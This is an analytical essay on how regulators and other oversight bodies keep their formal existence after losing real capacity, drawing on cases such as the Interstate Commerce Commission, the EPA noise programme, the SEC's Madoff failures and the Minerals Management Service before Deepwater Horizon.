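# Detecting oversight bodies that persist on paper after losing real capacity

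## What it means for an oversight body to exist only on paper

An oversight body is a regulator, inspectorate, board or reviewer whose job is to find and correct problems in someone else's conduct. Governments have set up such bodies for railroads, banks, drugs and, in the past few years, advanced AI. Companies also set them up for themselves. An oversight body can lose most of its ability to do this work and still keep its statute, offices and titles. It then looks much the same from outside, so the loss is easy to miss until something goes badly wrong.

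In December 1892, shortly before he became US attorney general, the corporate attorney Richard Olney gave an early description of an oversight body that existed mostly on paper. He advised the railroad president Charles Perkins not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, which had created the federal railroad regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission. The courts had already cut back the Commission's powers. Olney wrote that it satisfied the public demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected the Commission to lean further towards the railroads as it aged and to shield them from harsher laws, so he thought the wise course was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it".

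Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that Olney's letter shows only that one observer, possibly an interested one, predicted the Commission would take the railroads' side. Scholars have nonetheless quoted it for decades as evidence that the railroads had captured their regulator. Olney seems to have been right about the Commission's weakness. In May 1897 the Railroad Gazette printed a statement, apparently the Commission's own, opposing a bill to let railroads pool their business until Congress gave the Commission "the power in fact which it is supposed to have". That fits poorly with his prediction about whose side it would take, since a commission on the railroads' side would have had little reason to ask for that power.

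### Nominal and real capacity

An oversight body's nominal capacity is what it can do according to its statute, charter or organisation chart, and its real capacity is what it can do in practice. A hollowed-out body has lost most of its real capacity while its nominal capacity remains intact.

An oversight body can lose real authority while keeping its formal authority, even when everyone acts in good faith. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives a simple model of how this happens. A principal holds formal authority, meaning the right to decide, and an agent proposes projects. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. An informed principal picks her own favourite. An uninformed principal does best to rubber-stamp the agent's proposal, because a blind choice of her own could be worse.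 The agent therefore has real authority, meaning effective control over the decision, with probability (1 − E) × e. If e is 0.9 and the principal is informed 80% of the time, the agent controls 18% of decisions. If overwork means she is informed only 20% of the time, the agent controls 72%, even though her formal authority is unchanged.

Rubber-stamping makes sense in this model only because the agent's favourite project is, on average, good for the principal too. That may be true of a division manager and a chief executive, but it is a much less safe assumption about a regulated firm and its regulator. An overseer that knew it was poorly informed and distrusted the firm would withhold approval instead. The model therefore explains why overseers approve things without scrutiny when they are both ignorant and trusting.

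### Five steps and their arithmetic

For an overseer to correct a problem, five things have to happen:

1. Seeing: evidence of the problem reaches the body.
2. Understanding: someone there recognises what the evidence means.
3. Deciding: the people in charge resolve to do something about it.
4. Acting: the body carries the decision out.
5. Being heeded: the people responsible for the problem change what they do.

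If each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, all five succeed about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so a body that is fairly good at every step still fails to correct about two problems in three. To correct 80% of problems, it would need each step to succeed almost 96% of the time. A single weak step can also make the body fail in most cases. If four steps succeed 95% of the time and the fifth succeeds 10% of the time, the body corrects about 8% of problems.

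Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this kind of sum famous in a study of a federal development programme in Oakland. They counted the points at which somebody had to give clearance. According to Contemporary Thinkers' page on their book, *Implementation*, they calculated that the chance of success falls sharply as those points multiply, even under near-optimal conditions. Later writers thought the sum too gloomy. Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, added conditional probabilities and repeated attempts to account for officials who persist after a refusal, package several clearances together or create a bandwagon effect. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, objected that the probabilities had no empirical basis and that the model fitted only one special case. The 80% above is also open to the objection that it has no empirical basis, since it is a round number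 that nobody has measured.

The 33% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the steps fail independently. If we know only that each of the five steps works on 80% of cases, the overall rate could be anything from zero, if each step fails on a different fifth of the cases, to 80%, if they all fail on the same fifth. In practice, some cases are harder than others. Suppose every step always works on the easy half of cases, while on the hard half each step works 60% of the time, independently of the others. Each step still averages 80%, and the overall rate rises to 54%, but on the hard half it is only 8%. Such a body would have a respectable average but fail on nearly all the hard cases, which probably include most of the disasters.

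Steps can also replace one another. If a whistleblower line picks up 80% of problems independently of the inspectors, the chance of seeing a problem rises to 96%, and the chance that the whole chain succeeds rises to 39%. Repeating the entire chain helps more. With two independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 55%, and with three it is 70%.

Oversight bodies lose real capacity in four main ways, which break different steps in the chain. In capture, the regulated industry deliberately steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This breaks deciding, since captured officials may still see and understand problems. A lack of resources breaks seeing and acting, because inspections and lawsuits cost money, and it also breaks deciding when a board has too few members to vote. When understanding is lacking, that step breaks because nobody can interpret the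 evidence the body receives. A bypassed body still sees and understands problems, but the step of being heeded breaks because its findings no longer influence decisions.

### Four neighbouring cases

An oversight body can be weak without having been hollowed out. It may have been abolished or designed to be weak, it may be lawfully choosing restraint, or it may have made one mistake. Each of these distinctions has real borderline cases.

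American noise control is an awkward case for abolition because the office was abolished but its programme was hollowed out. In the 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had an Office of Noise Abatement and Control, which wrote noise standards and sponsored research. In 1981 Congress agreed to the Reagan administration's proposal to stop funding it, and the office's end was plain from the budget. But Congress left the Noise Control Act of 1972 in force, and the EPA remained responsible for enforcing it. This was an early instance of what legal scholars now call structural deregulation. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, examined the case in 1992. It knew of no other case in which Congress had defunded an ongoing programme that overrode state rules but had neither repealed the law nor dealt with the override.

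ACUS is itself weak by design. It was given only the power to make recommendations, so it had no stronger powers to lose. Olney's railroad commission is harder to classify. Congress had passed a law to regulate commerce, and the courts then limited the functions of the body that was to carry it out. The Commission was merely weak under the law as the courts read it, but it had lost something it needed to fulfill the purposes of the act, which the 1897 statement invoked. It seems better to judge the Commission by those purposes, because they and the public expectation stayed in place while it lost power.

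The noise programme also shows why lost capacity can be hard to distinguish from lawful restraint. When campaigners sued, the EPA's lawyers argued that Congress had decided more than 40 years earlier that the agency could reasonably stop new noise work and leave the matter to states and localities (E&E News, *EPA fights push to regulate noise pollution*). That is a serious argument, since Congress controls the money. A federal court rejected it in July 2026, finding that the agency had unreasonably delayed duties that the law made mandatory (Kurtz, 2026, *EPA Noise Control Act Ruling*). A practical test is whether the body can revisit its choice. An agency that reviews an old standard and leaves it alone is showing restraint, but ACUS found in 1992 that no procedure for re-examining the noise standards had existed for a decade.

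An oversight body can also make a single error, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, did when it failed to catch Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, which paid existing investors with new investors' money. The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, told a U.S. Senate hearing in September 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints between June 1992 and December 2008. It carried out three examinations and two investigations but never checked Madoff's trades with an independent third party. In one examination, the staff drafted a letter asking for outside trading data but did not send it. In 2001, two articles in reputable publications also questioned Madoff's oddly steady returns.

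The SEC's five failed inquiries into Madoff are hard to explain as one error. If each had an independent 50% chance of exposing him, all five would have failed only about 3% of the time. That figure makes bad luck look less plausible than it is, because people study this case precisely because it went wrong, and an unlucky run will turn up somewhere among the thousands of firms the SEC oversees. The details of the inquiries are stronger evidence that they shared a fault, so that repeating them added little. The 2004 and 2005 examinations both focused on front-running, which is trading ahead of customers' orders, and both teams either disregarded the contradictions they found or accepted Madoff's explanations.

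Yet the SEC as a whole still had real capacity. Its enforcement director, Robert Khuzami, told the senators that many of the same New York groups had won complicated reinsurance cases, with $800 million in penalties and repayments. John Walsh, who spoke for the examiners, said that the staff included people with the right expertise, but nobody had brought them in. The evidence also doesn't point to capture. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) found no improper connection that had influenced the work, and blamed systematic breakdowns in how the agency conducted it. As is often the case, "hollowed-out" seems to describe the function that failed better than the whole institution, which could still perform others.

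### Whether a hollowed-out body is worse than none

The Madoff case is also the best-documented support for a stronger claim, that an overseer of this kind can do more harm than an empty building. The argument goes as follows:

1. People take the existence of an overseer as evidence that somebody is checking (false assurance).
2. Because they believe this, they check less themselves (lowered vigilance).
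3. The body's legal or political position keeps others from doing its job (blocked alternatives).
4. What the body still catches is less than what lowered vigilance and blocked alternatives let through.
5. So the public is less safe than it would be with no body at all.

Invented numbers can illustrate the fourth premise. Suppose private checks would catch 40% of serious problems without an overseer and 25% with one. If the overseer independently catches 5%, the two together catch about 29%, so the public is worse off with the overseer. The overseer would need to catch 20% for the public to break even.

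Kotz's findings support the first premise. The inspector general's office found that the SEC's inquiries had reassured hesitant investors, and that Madoff cited them whenever a potential client had doubts, according to a passage reproduced in The Rational Walk's *SEC Madoff Failures* (2009). Senator Jeff Merkley told the hearing that the incompetent examinations had "greatly served Mr. Madoff". The evidence on vigilance is more mixed. Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*, a law firm's summary of the findings, reports that numerous private firms looked at the same red flags and decided to stay away, even though they had no power to compel answers. The SEC's assurance misled some investors and left others as careful as before, but the findings do not show how many of the reassured investors would otherwise have investigated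 further.

The noise programme is the clearest case of blocked alternatives. The EPA's old standards stayed in force after the programme's funding stopped, which prevented states and cities from adopting different ones. ACUS described the standards as frozen because neither the EPA nor the states were in a position to update them. This restriction applied only where the EPA had already issued a standard, and Kurtz, an acoustical consultant, notes that states and localities have handled most noise regulation since. Olney had in mind a political form of blocking, in which a tame commission reduces the pressure on Congress to pass anything stronger.

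The first argument for keeping a weakened body is that it can still deter violations, because a firm thinking of breaking a rule cannot know beforehand whether its case will be among the third that the overseer gets right. Carpenter and Moss similarly distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but leaves some. Case studies in their book cover agencies from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Transportation and found capture far from complete in each. This supports keeping a partly captured agency, but it is weaker support for keeping a body with no inspectors left, because firms can learn that it has none.

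Unused legal powers can also be revived. Quiet Communities (2023), a public interest group with over 200 members, brought the noise suit together with one affected resident. Summit Law Group's *Not a Quiet Victory*, written from the plaintiffs' side, reads the ruling as requiring renewed studies of noise pollution. Kurtz is more cautious, noting that the ruling created no noise limits or funding and that, as of August 2026, the court had not yet decided what the EPA must do. A duty left idle for more than four decades is a poor substitute for a working programme, but the plaintiffs could sue only because Congress had never repealed the law.

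When an oversight body closes, its records and staff are also lost. The SEC's Boston office understood the most detailed of the Madoff complaints, wanted an investigation and pressed the New York office to take it up. Better managers could have put those people to work immediately, whereas a new agency would have had to find and train such staff. The noise programme kept less, because its office was gone, though the EPA continued to distribute the information that the office had produced.

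In 1992, ACUS advised that Congress should, after a review, either repeal the Noise Control Act or fund the duties it imposes. Congress did neither. EPA's history page, *Noise and the Noise Control Act*, describes the noise laws as still in effect and "essentially unfunded".

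## Why weakened bodies are kept instead of closed

Congress left the noise laws in force without funding, which avoided both the cost of a working programme and a vote on repeal. Scholars in sociology, development economics, law and international relations have tried to explain why organisations outlive the work that justified them, and four of their accounts are relevant to oversight bodies. The accounts differ on who benefits from keeping an empty body. This matters for detection because whoever benefits has a reason to hide the loss of capacity.

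### Structure kept for legitimacy

The oldest of the four, *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), distinguishes an organisation's formal structure (its offices, programmes and written procedures) from what its staff do each day. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures to coordinate work, as the usual theory held, but also because the surrounding society regards them as the proper way to do things. A company that sets up a safety department looks responsible and becomes harder to accuse of negligence, whether or not the department makes anything safer. It thereby gains legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival.

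An organisation's approved structure can get in the way of its work. Following the structure strictly would be inefficient, and dropping it would lose the organisation outside support, so organisations tend to keep the structure but work differently in practice. Sociologists call this lasting gap decoupling. Because close inspection would expose the gap, members rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence and good faith": they assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs. On this account, a weakened body survives because outsiders reward its existence and few people inside look closely enough to learn how weak it is.

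The paper makes a theoretical argument that draws on earlier field research. Researchers had found that members of organisations often broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented, and that some inspection systems were too vague to coordinate anything. The theory also applies to effective organisations, since a capable inspectorate needs legitimacy too. It can explain how an empty body survives, but it gives an outsider no way to tell one from a working body.

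Power's *The Audit Society* applied a similar idea to auditing. Starting in the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. Power attributed this to political demands for accountability, and argued that audits often reassure people more than they inform them. An auditor who cannot judge the quality of surgery or teaching can still check whether the hospital or school has a system for reviewing its own quality, because such a system produces records. A clean report then reassures ministers and managers, even though nobody has examined a patient or observed a lesson.

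This is a serious worry for any overseer that mostly reviews other people's controls. Such reviews can still be useful, since a firm with no records of its own checks is probably worse run than one with good records. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019), which presents a later model of why the audit society persists, concludes that auditing does not inherently destroy value and may add to it.

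### Copying bodies that work elsewhere

Some bodies have the right form from the start and never acquire the function. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, studied governments that had spent decades reforming their institutions, often with foreign money, and had gained little ability to carry out policy. One technique that lets this failure continue is isomorphic mimicry, in which an organisation copies the outward form of successful organisations and thereby hides its own lack of function. It works roughly as follows:

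1. A ministry, court or regulator needs legitimacy to keep its funding and authority.
2. It can earn legitimacy through results, or by resembling a body that people believe works well in another country.
3. Results are slow and uncertain, while a new law, organisation chart or building can be ready for the funder's annual report.
4. If funders reward the resemblance, managers gain little from experimenting with ways to get results, and their staff just follow the rules.
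5. When performance fails to improve, everyone can respond with a better policy, more training or more money, and the cycle starts again.

In the Solomon Islands, which was recovering from violent conflict in the early 2000s, a large international mission spent millions of dollars on a modern courthouse and jail. The justice system would have seemed much improved to anyone judging it by these buildings, but officials used the courthouse only twice in its first year. The jail held a handful of inmates, magistrates seldom visited, and a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

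To show how widespread such stagnation is, Pritchett and colleagues calculated how long weak states would need to reach Singapore's level of capability at their average pace since independence. On a scale from 1 (Somalia) to 10 (Singapore), Myanmar stood at 2.5 in 2008. If it started from the bottom in 1948, it had gained 1.5 points in 60 years, or 0.025 a year, so the remaining 7.5 points would take 300 years. Across three such scales, the average for the 15 weakest countries was 672 years. These figures support the claim that capability grows very slowly, but they are weak evidence that mimicry is the reason, because war, poverty and bad government could produce the same numbers.

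Pritchett and colleagues also accept that copying is often sensible. Countries should copy a good vaccine as fast as they can. Copying is riskier for courts, regulators and schools, because their results depend on many individual judgements that cannot be copied from an organisation chart.

### Weakening an agency without repealing its rules

Decoupling and mimicry need nobody who wants the body to be weak. In the third account somebody does. Freeman and Jacobs (2021), in *Structural Deregulation*, two law professors, described how an American president can disable an agency while its statute and rules remain in force. They listed six main practices, each of which damages a different part of the agency's real capacity:

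- **Understaffing** leaves fewer people to look for problems and to pursue the ones they find.
- **Missing permanent leaders** make it harder to reach contested decisions, because a temporary head has less standing to defend them.
- **Sidelined expertise** leaves the agency with evidence that its decision-makers do not understand.
- **Reallocated resources** can starve one function while the agency's total budget looks healthy.
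- **Busywork** fills the hours that staff would otherwise spend on their legal duties.
- **A damaged reputation** makes outsiders less likely to heed the agency and good people less likely to join it.

Some losses of capacity would not show up in a count of employees. In early 2025 the Justice Department moved senior lawyers from environmental enforcement to immigration, according to *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2025). The department still employed the same lawyers, but its environmental work had lost their experience.

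The combined effect of these practices is also easy to underestimate, because no single cut looks fatal. If each of the five steps from seeing a problem to being heeded works 95% of the time, and the steps fail independently, the agency corrects about 77% of problems. If every step falls to 80%, the agency corrects only the 33% calculated earlier, which is less than half as many.

Repealing a rule is much more conspicuous than weakening the agency that enforces it. To repeal a rule, the agency normally has to announce its plan, invite public comment and defend its decision in court if somebody sues. The Administrative Procedure Act imposes these duties, but it exempts matters of agency management and personnel from its rulemaking requirements, and courts generally treat the president as outside the act altogether. Other laws protect civil servants, limit temporary appointments and restrict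 the withholding of money that Congress has voted, but Freeman and Jacobs found that presidents can work around them. The statutes that give agencies their duties seldom provide grounds for suing over lost capacity. Lost capacity also takes longer to restore than a repealed rule, because a new president can reinstate a rule more easily than rebuild a team of experienced people.

The most direct explanation for why a president would keep a weakened agency is that only Congress can abolish an agency it created by law. Freeman and Jacobs reported that closing the Department of Education would need congressional action, and that the administration therefore planned to hollow it out. This explanation fits the noise programme less well, because Congress agreed to that cut.

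The evidence is a set of examples, including Richard Nixon's withholding of appropriated funds and deliberate understaffing under Ronald Reagan, rather than a systematic count. Freeman and Jacobs exclude ordinary changes of priorities from their definition, but these can be hard to distinguish from a campaign against an agency. They may also have been too pessimistic about the courts. After federal judges temporarily blocked several measures in early 2025, they wondered whether they had been "too gloomy" about existing law. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026) noted that most of the administration's expansions of executive power, which included civil service cuts made without Congress, faced legal challenges. But those measures were fast and public, and a president who lets vacancies accumulate over four years gives opponents much less to sue over.

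### Organisations that carry on without progress

An organisation can also persist because nobody has enough reason to end it. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. Each had a secretariat or headquarters and aimed for at least free trade among its members.

Gray measured an organisation's vitality by its activity and its output. For activity, Gray used the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, which records whether an organisation met in a given year. For output, Gray compared the members' actual trade with the prediction of a gravity model, which estimates trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and whether they share a border, a language or a colonial past. An organisation counted as alive if it met at least once that year and its members traded at least as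 much as predicted. It was a zombie if it remained active but its members traded less than predicted. It was dead if the *Yearbook* left it out or listed it as inactive.

About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. These appear to be shares of yearly observations rather than of organisations, because an organisation could change category from year to year. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, became a zombie in 1994 and counted as alive again in 2013, after its members had resumed meeting.

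Gray suggests several reasons why zombies persist. Staff want to keep their jobs, and governments find it awkward to dissolve something they built. Membership can bring prestige or express a regional identity, and these benefits may exceed the modest cost of keeping an office open. Gray did not test these explanations, but found that zombies tended to have secretariats in less attractive cities than living organisations did, a rough proxy for how well they could recruit. The Caribbean Community put its secretariat in Guyana when the country was relatively prosperous. It kept the office there as conditions worsened, and struggled to fill senior posts.

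The trade measure has two weaknesses. Because economists fit gravity models so that the errors roughly cancel out across all pairs of countries, some groups will trade less than predicted whatever their secretariats do. The measure also misses success in other fields. The Economic Community of West African States made little progress on trade, but it turned to security in 1990 and built what is widely regarded as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system.

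Persistence is not guaranteed. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found in *Death of international organizations* that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died. This makes inertia look weaker than the word "zombie" suggests, though it is compatible with Gray's 10%, which covers only economic organisations and seems to count the years after an organisation has died.

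Keeping a dormant organisation can be a reasonable choice. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, argued that a dormant body can preserve legal authority and institutional memory at low cost. For example, the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation was set up in 1948 to coordinate the Marshall Plan. As the aid ran down in the 1950s, its members kept meeting but achieved less. In 1958 it could easily have seemed to have no future, but its members used those meetings to negotiate a new role, and in 1961 it became the OECD.

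### Who gains, and what would expose the gap

The four accounts point to different beneficiaries and different evidence.

| Account | Who gains from the empty form | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | The organisation, and anyone who can cite it as proof that somebody is checking | Following a sample of cases from the paperwork to what actually happened |
| Isomorphic mimicry | Officials who attract funding, and funders who can report a reform | Counting results, such as cases decided, instead of laws and buildings |
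| Structural deregulation | Leaders who want less enforcement without having to repeal anything | Several years of records on vacancies, transfers and spending, set against the agency's legal duties |
| Inertia and side benefits | Staff, and members who value prestige or the option of revival | Comparing output with the body's own past, or with what would be expected without it |

An outsider who assumes the wrong explanation may look at the wrong evidence. Comparing a body with its own past works well for detecting deliberate weakening, where several capacities should fall soon after new leaders arrive, but it fails for a mimic, which was never any stronger. Staff numbers help detect understaffing but can mislead about a decoupled body, which may be hiring people and writing procedures while making no progress on its real work.

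The accounts also differ on whether insiders will help. Staff whose agency is under attack from above have good reason to tell journalists and legislators, if they can do so safely. The staff of a zombie have reason to keep quiet, because they may lose their jobs if anyone notices how little it achieves. In the mimicry account, the funder is a poor source as well, because exposure would show that what it counted as a success was a failure.

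More than one explanation can apply to the same body. The Reagan administration's proposal to stop funding noise control looks like structural deregulation, but structural deregulation doesn't explain why later presidents and Congresses left the programme in the same state. Inertia probably explains more of the following four decades.

### Gaps that do no harm

A gap between form and practice is sometimes harmless, and it can protect good work from demands made for political show. Meyer and Rowan's argument allows for this, since an organisation that forced its staff to follow every fashionable procedure would work less efficiently. Suppose a minister demands that an inspectorate publish a high number of site visits. Experienced inspectors might meet the target with quick visits to safe sites and use the time they save on the dangerous ones. The public would learn little about the inspectors'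 real work from the published figures, but would be safer than if the inspectors had spread their effort evenly.

I would be wrong to count such an inspectorate as hollowed out, because it still finds and corrects problems.

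## When overseers come to serve those they oversee

A captured body works for the industry it regulates, unlike an inspectorate that sidesteps a pointless target. Capture is the best-known explanation for failed oversight, and people often settle on it before checking the alternatives.

### From Stigler's theory to a definition

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its standard form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where he argued that an industry typically acquires regulation and has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. A licensing law, for example, keeps newcomers out of an occupation, so those already in it can charge more. Industries tend to get such rules because each firm has far more at stake than each customer. Suppose a rule moves $50 million a year from ten million customers to ten firms. Each firm gains $5 million, enough to pay for a lot of lobbying,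 while each customer loses $5 and has little reason even to find out about the rule.

Stigler inferred the purpose of a regulation from its effects. The economist Roger Noll objected that this comes close to a tautology, because every regulation moves money between groups, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. Engstrom notes in *Corralling Capture* that, contrary to Stigler's theory, large, scattered groups often do quite well and concentrated interests sometimes lose spectacularly.

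Carpenter and Moss therefore include intent in their definition. Regulation counts as captured only if the industry's own "intent and action" steer it "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest. The definition covers both writing and applying rules. Carpenter and Moss grade capture by the harm to the public rather than by motive, so an agency could work entirely for the industry and still be only weakly captured.

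Stigler worried mostly about rules that shut out competitors, but Carpenter and Moss think what they call corrosive capture has caused more alarm in recent decades. In corrosive capture, firms make regulation weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires, usually by reducing costly rules and enforcement. In one possible example from the 2008 financial crisis, the regulator of US savings banks let IndyMac Bancorp backdate an injection of capital, which made the bank look healthier than it was and allowed it to avoid extra restrictions. Corrosive capture weakens the case for deregulation as a cure, because abolishing the rules would finish what the industry had started. When such capture is strong, replacing the whole arrangement may be a better remedy.

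### Capture without a bribe

Regulators can also come to favour an industry without expecting anything in return. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes three ways this can happen. Officials are more likely to accept the views of people they regard as part of their own group (identity), people they look up to (status), and people they know socially (relationships).

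Experiments suggest that each of these influences can be easy to create. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, even though the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In another experiment, people offered more money to partners whom the researchers had labelled "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz.

Bank regulators had many opportunities to identify with banks. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so officials often dealt with people much like themselves. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. When an executive there mistook an employee of the bank's existing regulator for one of the visitors, the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

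These experiments involved small stakes, and none of them showed a regulator changing a rule. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak fully conceded that it is hard to prove cultural capture happens, because regulatory decisions always have several sufficient causes. Engstrom objects that cultural capture starts to look like the ordinary competition of ideas, in which some arguments win. Carpenter and Moss count it as capture only if firms deliberately set out to shape officials' thinking for private gain at the public's expense. An official who absorbs the industry's outlook over years of friendly meetings may therefore not be captured in their sense, even if the resulting decisions are just as bad.

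### What it takes to show capture

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to provide three things:

1. An account of the public interest, stated clearly enough that somebody could show it to be mistaken.
2. A shift in policy away from that public interest and towards the industry's interest.
3. Action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

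A revolving door between an agency and its industry does not meet this standard. It gives officials a motive to please future employers, but it does not show that policy changed or that the industry caused the change. A single decision that favors a firm is also weak evidence, because it may be a mistake or may benefit the public too. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, complains that researchers have often found a correlation between an agency's decisions and an industry's wishes without ruling out such explanations.

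A hypothetical example shows why the definition requires a repeated pattern. Suppose one agency in five is captured, and that captured agencies side with industry in 90% of disputes while the others do so in 50%. One decision in industry's favor raises the chance that an agency is captured from 20% to 31%. Five in a row raise it to about 83% if the decisions are independent. They might not be independent if they share another cause, such as a president who campaigned on cheaper energy.

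Very few cases meet the full standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines until its abolition, comes closest in the United States, though even there they find proof of industry intent elusive. They accept that their standard may miss some real capture. That risk seems reasonable for a historian reaching a verdict, but a legislator deciding whether to open an inquiry should act on much less evidence.

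It also matters which decisions an investigator examines. Engstrom argues that rulemaking is fairly well protected because agencies must publish proposals and take comments. Individual enforcement decisions, including decisions to do nothing, are much harder for outsiders to see.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, regulated offshore drilling from 1982 to 2010. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the proceeds. On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil. Carrigan (2014), in *Captured by Disaster*, wrote that MMS seemed at first glance "perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history". But Carrigan objected that most observers went straight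 to asking why capture had happened, and gave less thought to how far it went or how much it contributed to the spill.

The law on offshore drilling treats "expeditious and orderly development, subject to environmental safeguards" as in the public interest, so MMS did not betray the public merely by approving a well. A fairer test is whether it kept its safeguards up to date with the risks it knew about.

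By that test, policy fell short well before 2010. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Supplemental Information Regarding Federal Regulation of Deepwater Drilling* (2010), a memo by the committee's Democratic staff, MMS received a series of reports between 2001 and 2004 that questioned the reliability of blowout preventers, the seabed devices that are supposed to seal a well in an emergency. One report recommended fitting deepwater preventers with two sets of the blades that cut through the drill pipe, but MMS did not require the second set. It asked operators to show that their existing blades could cut the pipe, but an MMS drilling engineer in New Orleans later testified that nobody had told him to look for this information. In 2003 MMS also exempted most operators in the Gulf from describing how a blowout might unfold, and BP's plan for Macondo contained no such description.

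The best evidence of industry action concerns cement, which holds a well's steel casing in place and keeps oil and gas from escaping around it. In June 2000 MMS asked for comments on better cementing practices because it doubted that leaving the method to operators had worked. A committee representing 70 operating companies replied that it would oppose prescriptive requirements. MMS included none in its final rule in February 2003 and said it would reconsider after the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, finished its own guidelines.

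This comes close to meeting the standard, since the industry acted and got what it wanted. But it acted through a public comment process that exists for this purpose, and its argument was not absurd, because a rule that prescribes a method can go out of date, and prescribing a result instead leaves room for better methods. The companies clearly intended to avoid the requirement. Carpenter and Moss also require that they knew they were pushing policy away from the public interest, which is less clear.

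The evidence from individual inspections is stronger. The Department of the Interior's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010) drew on interviews with more than 140 employees. Most of the inspectors interviewed said companies often pressed them to report fewer violations. One new inspector issued several citations on his first day on a platform, and the company complained about his "rude and unprofessional behavior" before he got back to the office. Engineers described operators who called one district office after another until somebody approved their request. Scientists reported that some managers had toned down findings of environmental risk to speed up approvals. The employees gave these accounts after a disaster that had embarrassed their agency, but the accounts describe deliberate pressure by companies and some managers who gave in to it.

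*Structured to Fail* (Carrigan, 2012) describes reports from September 2008 in which the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that staff who sold oil on the government's behalf had accepted meals, trips and golf outings from oil companies, and that two had had brief sexual relationships with industry contacts. They worked in the revenue division, which was based in Colorado and did not inspect rigs. A May 2010 report is more relevant to safety. It found that employees at the Lake Charles office in Louisiana, one of five that oversaw operations in the Gulf, had accepted hunting and fishing trips, though the practice had ended in 2007. None of these findings shows that gifts weakened the rules that mattered at Macondo.

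### The agency's conflicting jobs

Many critics blamed the decision to put one agency in charge of both safety and revenue. The presidential commission on the spill thought MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Carrigan's research gives the general worry some support. Across 144 federal agencies, regulators that also had other jobs performed worse on average.

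But Carrigan doubts that revenue collection corrupted safety regulation at MMS. The agency kept the two functions in separate divisions, hundreds of miles apart, and its recurring problem was that the divisions struggled to share production data. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), The Regulatory Review's summary of Carrigan's argument, adds that Congress paid far more attention to the revenue. The more serious conflict was probably between safety and leasing, which the same division handled. The Interior Department found that, in some cases, employees' bonuses reportedly depended on meeting deadlines for leasing or development approvals.

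Elected politicians also wanted more drilling. In 2001 President George W. Bush ordered agencies to speed up energy projects. *Why Agencies Fail*, a political scientist's commentary, argues that MMS was doing "precisely" what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it expedited BP's permit. An agency that follows elected leaders is not captured just because an industry likes the result, but capture is harder to rule out when the industry helps write the leaders' instructions. The House memo reports that API supplied draft language for another of Bush's orders, which made agencies describe how their regulations might harm energy supply.

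### Capture or incapacity?

MMS also had too few inspectors. The Interior Department counted 55 for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 54, compared with one for every five in the Pacific region. The House memo gives an even lower ratio, with 60 inspectors for almost 4,000 facilities. According to the memo, MMS had employed nearly as many inspectors in 1985, but the number of producing deepwater wells in the Gulf rose from 65 that year to 602 in 2009.

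MMS inspectors had no formal training programme or certification, and some relied on company representatives to explain the equipment they were inspecting. Interior's land-based oil inspectors had to complete a programme of more than a year and pass an exam. MMS could fine a company at most $35,000 per violation per day, while many operators spent $500,000 to $1 million a day running a facility. In 2009 the agency issued 2,298 citations, referred 87 for civil penalties and carried out only 50 follow-up inspections.

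MMS lacked some necessary rules, so more inspectors would not have been enough. The blog post *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011) reproduces the commission's finding that MMS did not require a negative-pressure test, which checks whether a well is properly sealed. The crew at Macondo ran one anyway and misread it. MMS relied heavily on API's standards, but the Interior Department doubted that the agency had enough experts to judge them. The commission thought API tended to settle on standards almost any operator could meet, according to an extract in Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report*.

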